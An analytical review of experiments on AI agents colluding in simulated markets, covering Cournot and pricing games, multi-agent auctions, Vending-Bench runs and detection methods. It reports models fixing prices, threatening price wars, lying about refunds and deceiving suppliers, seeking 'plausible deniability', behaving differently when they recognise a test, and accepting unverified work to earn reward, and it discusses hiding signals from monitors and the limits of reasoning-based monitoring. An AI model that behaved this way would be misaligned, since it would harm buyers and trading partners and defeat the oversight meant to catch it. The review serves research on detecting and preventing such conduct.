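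In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied a market with a single good, where each firm also chose how much to invest in lowering its costs. Two GPT-4 agents played nine runs of 300 periods. They sometimes produced as little as half the competitive quantity, and the average price in a run ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive price. According to the abstract, prices rose up to 200% above the competitive price, which would be triple, but the results show them reaching about 200% *of* it, or roughly double.

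Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back output on purpose. They had GPT-4 compete against a program that always produced the competitive quantity, and against one that always chose the most profitable reply to the previous period. GPT-4 found the competitive quantity in all three runs against each program. It also invested close to the optimal amount when it played against a copy of itself, so it evidently understood a good part of the market.

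A further argument is less convincing. At any point in the interaction between the two GPT-4 agents, output would have returned to the competitive level within a few rounds if both firms had switched to the most profitable reply. That is true if both firms calculate perfectly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have found its way back to that level. Learning against another learner is harder than learning against a fixed program, because the other learner's behavior keeps changing. A forced deviation like the one Calvano and colleagues used would be better evidence, since it would show whether an agent that expands its output gets punished.

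With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level in three runs. The four larger firms cut production, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its competitive quantity and at times more than doubled its profit. It could sell more without lowering the high price much, and the others apparently tolerated this. Buyers overpaid even though this doesn't look like a cartel in which every firm follows the same rule.

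### High prices without a threat

The high prices described so far came from either punishment or what might be a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without either.

One seller in the model uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm. Over a long time, such an algorithm earns on average almost as much as the best single price would have earned, whatever the rival did. This is a sensible property for a pricing program, and many standard algorithms have it. The other seller arrives later, observes the market with the learner in it, and picks a program that earns it a decent profit. That program may simply draw prices at random from a fixed distribution and ignore everything the learner does.

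A small example shows how this can raise prices. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 10 for it, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. If the sellers kept undercutting each other, the price would end up near zero. Now suppose the learner's rival tosses a coin each period and charges either 4 or 10. If the learner charges just under 4, it always makes the sale and earns almost 4. If it charges just under 10, it makes the sale half the time and earns almost 5 on average, so it learns to charge just under 10. Buyers then pay 4 half the time and almost 10 the other half, or about 7 on average. The rival earns only 2 per period on average, but that is far more than it would earn in a price war.

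The second seller can't threaten anybody, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does. The learner isn't designed to punish either, and only searches for the price that earns the most. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that with any no-regret learner, prices end up at some fixed share of the monopoly price, as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The share they can prove is small, but their numerical results suggest it is at least 74%. The first seller profits too, so it has little reason to replace its program.

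The learner's response to undercutting deters the second seller from doing it more often, as punishment does in ordinary collusion. If the second seller charged 9.50 every time, it would make every sale at first. But the learner would soon find that 9.49 works better, and the second seller would then sell nothing. The learner is only competing, though, and would respond the same way to any rival at any price level, so its response is a threat only in the sense that matching a competitor's discount is one.

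The high prices also need not result from a mistake by either seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show this for learners that meet a stricter condition called "no swap regret", which means that the learner couldn't have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Against such a learner, the second seller can choose a fixed lottery over prices such that neither seller would gain by switching to any other program.

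When both sellers use learners of this stricter kind, prices fall to the competitive level. In this simple market, the same happens when both use certain common no-regret algorithms. So whether a program harms buyers can depend on the rival it faces, and nobody can tell by looking at that program alone. The model makes strong assumptions: there are only two sellers, each can see the probabilities behind the other's prices, and buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum. The last assumption makes high prices more profitable than they usually are, because in most markets some customers would not buy at those prices.

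Two identical pricing programs that use no randomness can also keep prices high without threats, according to 2021 work by Hansen and colleagues, cited by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. The programs try the same new prices at the same time, so neither ever charges less than the other and neither learns that undercutting would raise its profit.

These cases make collusion hard to define. Many economists say that it requires a scheme of reward and punishment, partly to exclude programs that are just bad at their job and that firms would soon replace. The Q-learning programs clearly fit that definition, and the GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiments may fit it. The coin-tossing seller doesn't, although its buyers pay about 7 for something that would cost them almost nothing under competition. Fish and colleagues prefer a broader definition, which covers any case where learning algorithms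 produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to do so. That includes the coin-tossing seller, but it also includes programs that simply fail to learn. An investigator who uses the narrow definition will look for threats and won't find any in the coin-tossing seller's program.

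## What do competing agents do when they can talk to each other?

Talking should make collusion easier to start, but not necessarily more stable. Sellers that can talk don't have to find a common price by trial and error, because one of them can propose it. But they still have a reason to cheat. In the two-seller market, undercutting a price of 11 gains a seller just as much whether the two agreed on that price or reached it without talking, and no court will enforce a price-fixing deal.

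In a pricing game that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round. One agent's first message also offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would have divided up the market. Without the channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny, but Anthropic doesn't report the prices, so they could have matched at the wholesale price of 10 or at 20. It also doesn't report the number of runs or which of its models played. The game shows that agents will fix prices unprompted, but not how often they do it or how much it costs buyers.

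Talking doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could exchange messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic attributes both results to similar agents' tendency to act alike. Sellers that run on different models might find it harder to agree, but price fixing still occurred in other experiments that mixed models.

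### Six traders and a chat channel

In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, six language models, three buyers and three sellers, traded in an eight-round auction. In each round, every buyer secretly submitted a bid and every seller an asking price. Software then matched bids with asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint, so a seller asking 40 and a buyer bidding 64 would trade at 52. A seller that asks for more gets a better price but may lose the sale to a cheaper seller. That risk mostly disappears if all the sellers agree on a minimum.

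The agents saw past trades but not their rivals' current offers. They could message anybody or stay silent, and their instructions didn't suggest topics. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit. They also described it as "solely" an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have encouraged agents to treat legal compliance as somebody else's responsibility.

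Models from every major developer used the channel to propose minimum prices. Some took turns. GPT-4o, for example, suggested asking 70 while its rival asked 71, then swapping in the next round. Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed the price from 66 to 83 and should keep asking 85. In one game, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent out a list of the price each seller should ask.

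OpenAI's o3 then read the game records and scored each agent's conduct for "illegality" out of 10. The table gives the share of games in which a model scored at least 7, for both models that write out their reasoning before acting and models that answer directly.

| Developer | Reasoning models | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30% | Grok 3: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71% | V3: 26% |
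| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51% | GPT-4o: 23% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% | not tested |
| Anthropic | not tested | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |

Qwen-3 and Mistral Medium 3 reached 57% and 47%. Where a developer had both reasoning and non-reasoning models in the test, the reasoning models scored higher. Claude Opus 4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the gap between its 36% and Grok 4's 75% is weak evidence of a difference between the two companies.

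The percentages also depend on o3's judgement, and o3 was one of the models it graded. The study doesn't report any check of o3's scores against a lawyer's. A high score also doesn't require a high price. DeepSeek R1 got 10 out of 10 for a game in which one of the price floors it proposed was 66, when its cost was 65.

Some of the conduct that o3 marked as illegal isn't a cartel. In a set of games where sellers couldn't message each other, o3 gave Claude Opus 4 a 9 for repeatedly arranging to ask 40 while one buyer bid 64. This shuts out the other traders and would probably break an exchange's rules, but a buyer and a seller aren't rivals, and in most markets people would call their agreement a sale. DeepSeek R1 got a 10 for a similar arrangement meant to undercut the other sellers, which is close to the opposite of price fixing. The messages are good evidence that many models will propose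 a cartel without a hint, but the 75% is not a reliable measure of how often they form one.

### A year of running vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a test called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers by email, haggles with them and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can win most of the sales. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the instructions tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance.

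In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another and proposed fixed prices of $2.50 and $3.00, the business magazine Inc. reports. It recruited all three rivals. When one ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World.

Charging a desperate rival a high price is hard bargaining rather than collusion. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that recent Claude models had also used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. That can keep customer prices high even if the competitor would rather cut them. The report also says that the same models lied about paying refunds.

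### What a change in training did

Anthropic attributes some of this behaviour to training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic writes that it had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out for Opus 4.8. According to the card, Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misaligned behaviour in the vending test.

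In its own account, published the same day, Andon Labs said the deception and power-seeking had gone but Opus 4.8 still formed cartels, though less often than earlier models. In one run, it agreed to coordinate and raised the prices of its core drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed price, and told one that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves".

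So the training may explain the lying better than it explains the cartels. Even for the lying, the only evidence is a comparison of two models, which probably differed in other ways too. And Anthropic's training of Opus 4.7 can't explain why models from other developers proposed price floors in the auction.

Leaving out the training also cost Opus 4.8 money. At the highest reasoning setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the next setting down, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high from genuine ones. Developers who want to sell a capable business agent therefore have a reason to bring such training back, and Anthropic says it is working on a version that keeps the model honest.

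Twelve days later, Andon Labs published *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with results for another new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The model started every cartel that formed in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

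Fable 5 started cartels but finished the Arena with less money than both of its rivals, including the one that always refused to join. A seller outside a cartel can profit from the others' restraint, as the smallest firm did in Deshpande and Jacobson's market, but five runs are too few to show that this happened in the Arena.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two competing sellers, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to charge at least $2.15 for a bottled drink, then charged $2.14 itself. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of Andon Labs' findings. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty,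 but the management never intervened. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. The ability to exchange messages made cheating more profitable in this case, because the other sellers had set their prices where Sol asked them to.

By September, the newest models had stopped colluding in this test, at least in the four Arena games that Andon Labs ran for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). None of the three models fixed prices, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. Collusion has varied between releases with no steady trend, and a model that doesn't form cartels may still cheat in other ways.

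### Are the agents only playing a game?

An agent told to do whatever it takes in a simulated business may see price fixing as a legitimate move because no real customer pays more, just as an honest person may bluff at poker. If so, these experiments show how agents play games but are weak evidence of what they would do in a real shop.

Some evidence supports this objection. Opus 4.8 often realised it was in a simulation, according to Andon Labs, and before joining one cartel it reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination by message. Anthropic found that the model easily told fully simulated tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model could tell real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

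Andon Labs found that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the vending test and recalled details of the paper that describes it, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. If suspecting a test can change how a model does business, its behaviour in the test may not be a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

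Agents that ran real vending machines were also far from ruthless. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents made no meaningful profit because they were too generous. But these were older models, and we can't infer how an agent would treat a rival from its generosity to customers.

However, the models' recorded reasoning often doesn't read like that of a player making a permitted move. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", which a player wouldn't need if the rules allowed the move. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, which means it didn't think a simulation permits everything.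 Andon Labs speculates that the model decides which acts to refuse by how easily somebody could detect them rather than by how much harm they do, but warns against reading too much into one test.

Other models facing much the same task behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined because, it wrote, ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Models told to maximise profit can evidently still refuse. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused too, but apparently because it feared punishment. That fear would restrain it in a real market only if it expected to be caught.

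In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says that this sort of scheming is less likely in the models people use, because developers put them through final rounds of testing and training. That offers little reassurance about Opus 4.8, at least, which fixed prices in tests reported in its system card. Anthropic states that the card's results come from the final version of the model, with safeguards, unless it says otherwise.

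I find the objection strongest as a warning about frequencies: nobody should take 9 runs in 12 as a forecast for real shops.

 

Buyers pay the higher price whether or not the agent thinks the market is real. A real shop owner may well tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agent would then see much the same text about prices, sales and rivals as in a test. An agent that colludes only in markets it thinks are simulated is harmless only if it never mistakes a real market for a simulated one. Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a test, but real suppliers also go bankrupt, so an agent could see the same event in a real market.

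## Would the collusion seen in experiments survive in a real market?

In most of the pricing experiments described so far, copies of one model competed under the same instructions and with the same information. Real sellers differ more. One may need profit this quarter while another can wait for years, some pay for data on their rivals' prices, and they may rent their agents from different suppliers. If collusion depends on sellers being alike, these differences could protect buyers even if nobody intervenes.

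### Impatience and missing data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this in the simulated market used by Calvano and colleagues. A unit costs 1 to make, and with two sellers the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The agents ran on an open DeepSeek model. Patient agents were instructed to give the next period's profit a weight of 0.95, and short-sighted agents a weight of 0.

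On average over ten runs, two patient agents settled at 22% above the competitive price. Two short-sighted agents settled almost exactly at the competitive price, and one patient and one short-sighted agent settled 10% above it. When both agents were patient but one couldn't see the other's past prices, they settled 7% above it.

Theory predicts that missing data makes collusion harder. Suppose a seller in the earlier two-seller market considers undercutting the price of 11 for one period, and its rival may not notice. The high price holds only if w is at least 0.53 when the rival always notices, 0.69 when it notices half the time, and 0.92 when it notices one time in ten. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, though, the seller without data held its price at 1.60 and ignored the other seller's attempt to go higher, rather than being cheated out of a high price. The other seller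 therefore settled at 1.55 and took some of its customers.

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. They report only prices, but their demand formula also gives the collusion index if both sellers charge the average price:

| Two sellers | DeepSeek: price above competitive level | DeepSeek: collusion index | GPT-5-mini: price above competitive level | GPT-5-mini: collusion index |
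|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 0.91 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 0.49 | 36% | 0.96 |
| Both patient, one without rival's prices | 7% | 0.36 | 42% | 0.83 |

With GPT-5-mini, the differences lowered the price but made collusion more profitable. Two patient agents charged about 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many customers that they earned little more than under competition. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to 2.00, close to the price a cartel would choose. Buyers benefited from the lower price but still paid 36% more than the competitive price. "Fragile" therefore describes the DeepSeek results much better than these.

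### How a larger model becomes the leader

Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one of 14 billion, prices settled 21% above the competitive level. But they took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model.

In one run, the larger model held its price fairly steady at about 1.82 from early on, and often wrote that it wanted to avoid a price war. It changed its price 48 times in the first 344 periods, compared with 83 times for the smaller model. A steady price is easier to match, and the smaller model gradually learned to stay close to it. After the smaller model settled near 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75 and won extra sales. This is only a plausible explanation of why size didn't matter, because it rests on one run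 and on the reasons the agents gave.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented a stable high price. The two never settled within 1,000 periods, and the lower of their final prices was 2% to 8% above the competitive level. However, the Q-learning program had trained against a copy of itself, and Calvano and colleagues had found that such programs are poor at colluding with new partners at first. In 1,000 periods, the program had little time to adjust.

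### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also tried larger groups of patient DeepSeek agents. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, which the researchers put at 36% above the competitive level, and four charged 1.63 (11% above). Prices among five sellers hadn't settled after 1,000 periods, when the lowest price averaged 1.51 (3% above). The researchers conclude that collusion breaks up as sellers are added.

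These percentages are too low because they use the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as more sellers join. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same formula gives about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. Prices were therefore 46% above the competitive level with three sellers. Those three charged exactly their monopoly price of 2.00, although agents might also pick 2.00 because it is a round number. Prices fell with a fourth and fifth seller, but were still 23% and 15% above the competitive level.

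### Four model families in one market

Lee put four sellers in this market, each run by one of four cheap models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek's Flash. The sellers couldn't communicate. Lee tested each model on its own, every two-and-two split, and a market with one of each, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The last column of the table shows how buyers fared on a scale where 1 is competition and 0 is monopoly.

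| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
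| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The index was negative for four GPT sellers because they priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away. Four of the all-Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

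On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Which models were in the mix mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both adjusted for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so the price tended to stay where it was by then. With Gemini in the market, prices started higher and usually ended higher. With Claude and DeepSeek, prices started lower, and DeepSeek's frequent undercutting pulled them down further before Claude stopped reacting. GPT never settled on a price, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices moving in nearly every market.

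Gemini raised prices but gained less from it than its partners. The two-seller market from earlier shows why this can happen. Suppose one seller picks a price and sticks to it, and the other then charges whatever earns it the most. The leader earns the most by charging 8.43, and the follower then charges 8.11. Each seller earns 72 under competition, but here the leader earns 72.3 and the follower 74.6, because the follower benefits from the leader's high price and also takes some of its customers.

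In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. Gemini could retaliate, but after the first 30 periods it cut its own price after a new undercut only 22% of the time. In the markets with two sellers from each of two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

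Lee's best evidence that diversity protects buyers is the market with one of each model, where half of the 20 runs ended near the competitive price. But this was also the only market with more than two models, and one of its sellers ran on GPT, so the design can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of GPT. None of the other mixes showed a statistically significant difference from single-model markets after Lee corrected for testing seven mixes. Lee also set the models' reasoning as low as possible, and more capable models may behave differently.

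### What the harness lets the agent see

Two firms can rent the same model and still set very different prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Conventional learning programs mostly end up pricing close to cost in this market, though some need millions of periods to get there.

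One type of agent chose a price every period and saw all past prices, including its rival's. When two of these agents competed, buyers kept 15% of the surplus, the total value that trade creates for buyers and sellers. Another type saw only summaries of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned probabilities to a list of prices, and software drew the actual prices using those probabilities. When two agents of this type competed, buyers kept 95%.

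These agents differed in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated goods. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agents had to give probabilities. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved an index that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. Making all the changes together lowered the index to 0.13. Results varied widely between runs, and each setup was run only five times, but the overall result agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding about missing data.

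Hiding prices doesn't always keep them competitive, however. In one run with identical goods, an agent that saw everything competed against one that couldn't see its rival's price. The second agent noticed that it kept selling at high prices, so it raised its prices too. Prices stayed well above the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods.

A firm may want a language-model agent even where nobody colludes. The agent that saw only summaries also competed against conventional learning programs, and it earned more than 70% of the two sellers' joint profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. The first firm to adopt such an agent might therefore lower prices, and buyers might not lose out until its rivals adopt agents too.

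### Habits that outlast the reward

Collusion might also not survive in a real market because firms replace software, revise its goals and react when something looks wrong. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens after such changes, but in a joint checking task rather than a price market.

Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs and then judged each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of it. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and messages were limited to 200, so following the rules always meant rejecting. But the agents earned points for correctly judging the work, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both accept. After pairs had colluded twice, he saved their histories and restarted each one under different conditions.

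Telling the agents that the reward had ended did not reliably stop them from accepting each other's work. GPT-6-Luna pairs still did so in 56% of episodes, Gemini pairs in 97% and DeepSeek pairs in 100%. Pairs that had never received a reward never did. A penalty without an explanation had little effect. When an audit message explained the violation, the rate fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% for the other two models.

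Replacing one agent worked only partly. Without the reward, the newcomer always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. With the reward in place, collusion often came back within five episodes, even when the newcomer ran on a different model. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Deleting only the messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually didn't.

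The most effective remedy was to fix the channel so that complete logs could get through. The agents then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

This looks more like a habit than a conspiracy. The agents had worked around a rule they couldn't satisfy, and in a small side test with GPT-6-Luna, no agent lied to an auditor to protect its partner. A cartel forms because collusion is profitable, so there is no broken channel to fix.

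Cahyono also tried two price markets, but neither gave a usable test. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, new agents started near the highest price allowed, so replacing a colluding seller raised prices instead of restoring competition. In the second market, an auction, sellers with wiped memories matched the old price by reading the public record of past trades. An agent with no memory can therefore still pick up an old price if the market displays it, although most of these auctions were trading near or below the competitive price anyway.

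### Petrol stations and other real markets

The clearest field evidence comes from German petrol stations using conventional pricing software. A 2024 study by Assad, Clark and colleagues, summarised by Lee, looked at places where two stations compete. Margins rose after both stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software merely helped a station set better prices, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition between the stations.

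Keppo and colleagues read this as a sign that collusion may need similar sellers. But two stations that both use software may use different programs, so the finding doesn't show that a variety of programs would have kept margins down. Other research suggests that one seller can be enough. Lee reports that Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology, and that Musolff found patterns on Amazon in 2022 consistent with tacit collusion.

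No comparable evidence seems to exist for language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using them for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist, and the field studies in Lee's October 2026 review all concern conventional software. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but the announcement doesn't show what happened to fares or how rivals responded.

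No field study has yet shown that language-model agents raise prices in a real market, with or without communicating. Nor has any shown that differences between sellers keep prices down there. It is also unclear how much difference human oversight would make. Bichler and colleagues note that some suppliers now offer systems in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. That person might stop a strange price, but would have little reason to reject one that matches a competitor's and earns a good profit.

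The lack of field evidence is only weakly reassuring, because such evidence can take years to appear. German petrol stations widely adopted pricing software from 2017, but no journal published the study of their margins until 2024.

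## Can collusion between agents be detected, prevented or punished?

Investigators can look for collusion in the prices agents charge, the messages they send and the reasoning that many of them write out before they act. Prices are usually the easiest evidence to get, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the sellers' costs.

### Prices that look normal

In the two-seller market from earlier, where each unit costs 2 to make, a price of 9.5 earns the sellers three quarters of a cartel's extra profit. If each unit cost 4.25, 9.5 would be the competitive price, and if each cost 6.5, even the cartel's price of 11 would be competitive. An authority can demand a firm's cost records, but it first needs some reason to suspect the firm.

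Authorities therefore look for suspicious patterns. *Institutional AI* automates this for its market with two firms and two goods. A monitoring program checks whether the firms change their output in the same direction at the same time, whether their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds, whether one firm dominates a good, and whether a firm concentrates on one good. All of these patterns can have innocent causes. For instance, a jump in the price of oil makes every petrol station raise its prices in the same week.

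Testing the software itself should give clearer evidence because software, unlike a sales manager, can be rerun with one price changed. Calvano and colleagues made one program undercut another and watched the second punish it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, suggest testing language models in a similar way, by showing an agent price cuts that its rival never made and seeing how it responds. These tests take a lot of computing, though, and an agent that recognises the test may change its behaviour. They would also miss the coin-tossing seller described earlier, which keeps its rival's price high without responding to anything.

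All of this assumes that somebody can see the prices. When agents bargain privately, there is no public price. In Anthropic's classified market, the price of the same broken bike depended on which model represented the seller. Suppose three shops' agents secretly agree never to sell a product below $50, and their deals close at $52, $58 and $71 because some buyers' agents bargain better than others. Each buyer sees only one price, and the spread looks like ordinary haggling. To find the floor, an investigator would need records of many deals from several firms. *Institutional AI* points out that privacy law and the lack of a record-keeper that everyone trusts limit how far anyone can pool such records.

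Hidden discounts also make collusion harder to sustain, so the sellers would probably have to tell each other about their deals to maintain a price floor. Those messages would be better evidence of collusion than the prices are.

### Honest reasoning and collusive prices

In the experiments with a chat channel, agents wrote openly about price floors, so anyone who read the messages would have caught them. Agents that expect their messages to be read might be more careful. *Institutional AI* cites research on models that hide information in innocent-looking text, and notes that prices, quantities and timing can carry signals too.

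An agent's written reasoning might reveal collusion that its messages don't. The usual worry is that this reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't describe what drives the agent's decisions. Lee and Park tested whether faithfulness distinguishes colluding agents from competing ones. They ran nine models, each against copies of itself, for 300 rounds in the price market that Calvano and colleagues used. Eight of the models also played in a version with three sellers.

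Structural faithfulness measures whether an agent names the right causes. In the two-seller market, another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed its causal claims, such as that a competitor's price affects the agent's sales. Statistical tests then identified which quantities helped predict which others. The score is close to 1 when the claims and the test results agree on which quantities are linked and in which direction.

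Intent faithfulness measures whether an agent's stated attitude matches its prices. Lee and Park used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labeled a price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about the same. The intent gap is 0 if each label is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if the reasoning and prices have no label in common.

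The faithfulness scores in this table come from the two-seller market:

| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
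| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 described the causes of its prices more accurately than any other model and still earned more than half of a cartel's extra profit. An agent can be honest about its reasons for setting collusive prices because keeping a price high to avoid a price war sounds like good business, and nobody has told the agent that it's a problem. A monitor that looks for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour would find little wrong. It might also flag the wrong agents, since all four models with a positive index had a smaller intent gap than the five with a negative index.

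Lee and Park's experiment does not fully support their subtitle's claim that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect collusion". They measured whether the reasoning was accurate, not whether a reader would recognise collusion in it. They grant that a regulator could spot the collusive Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone, though nothing would prompt the regulator to look.

The measures are also crude. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither charges more than the other. Sonnet 4.5's structural score may be low simply because its price hardly moved, which would leave the statistical tests little variation to analyze. In one three-seller run, it settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds.

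### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest way to prevent collusion is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, and the average price fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. That price, 1.04, barely covered the cost of 1, so a firm that wanted to make money would soon delete the sentence. The researchers ran this test only five times.

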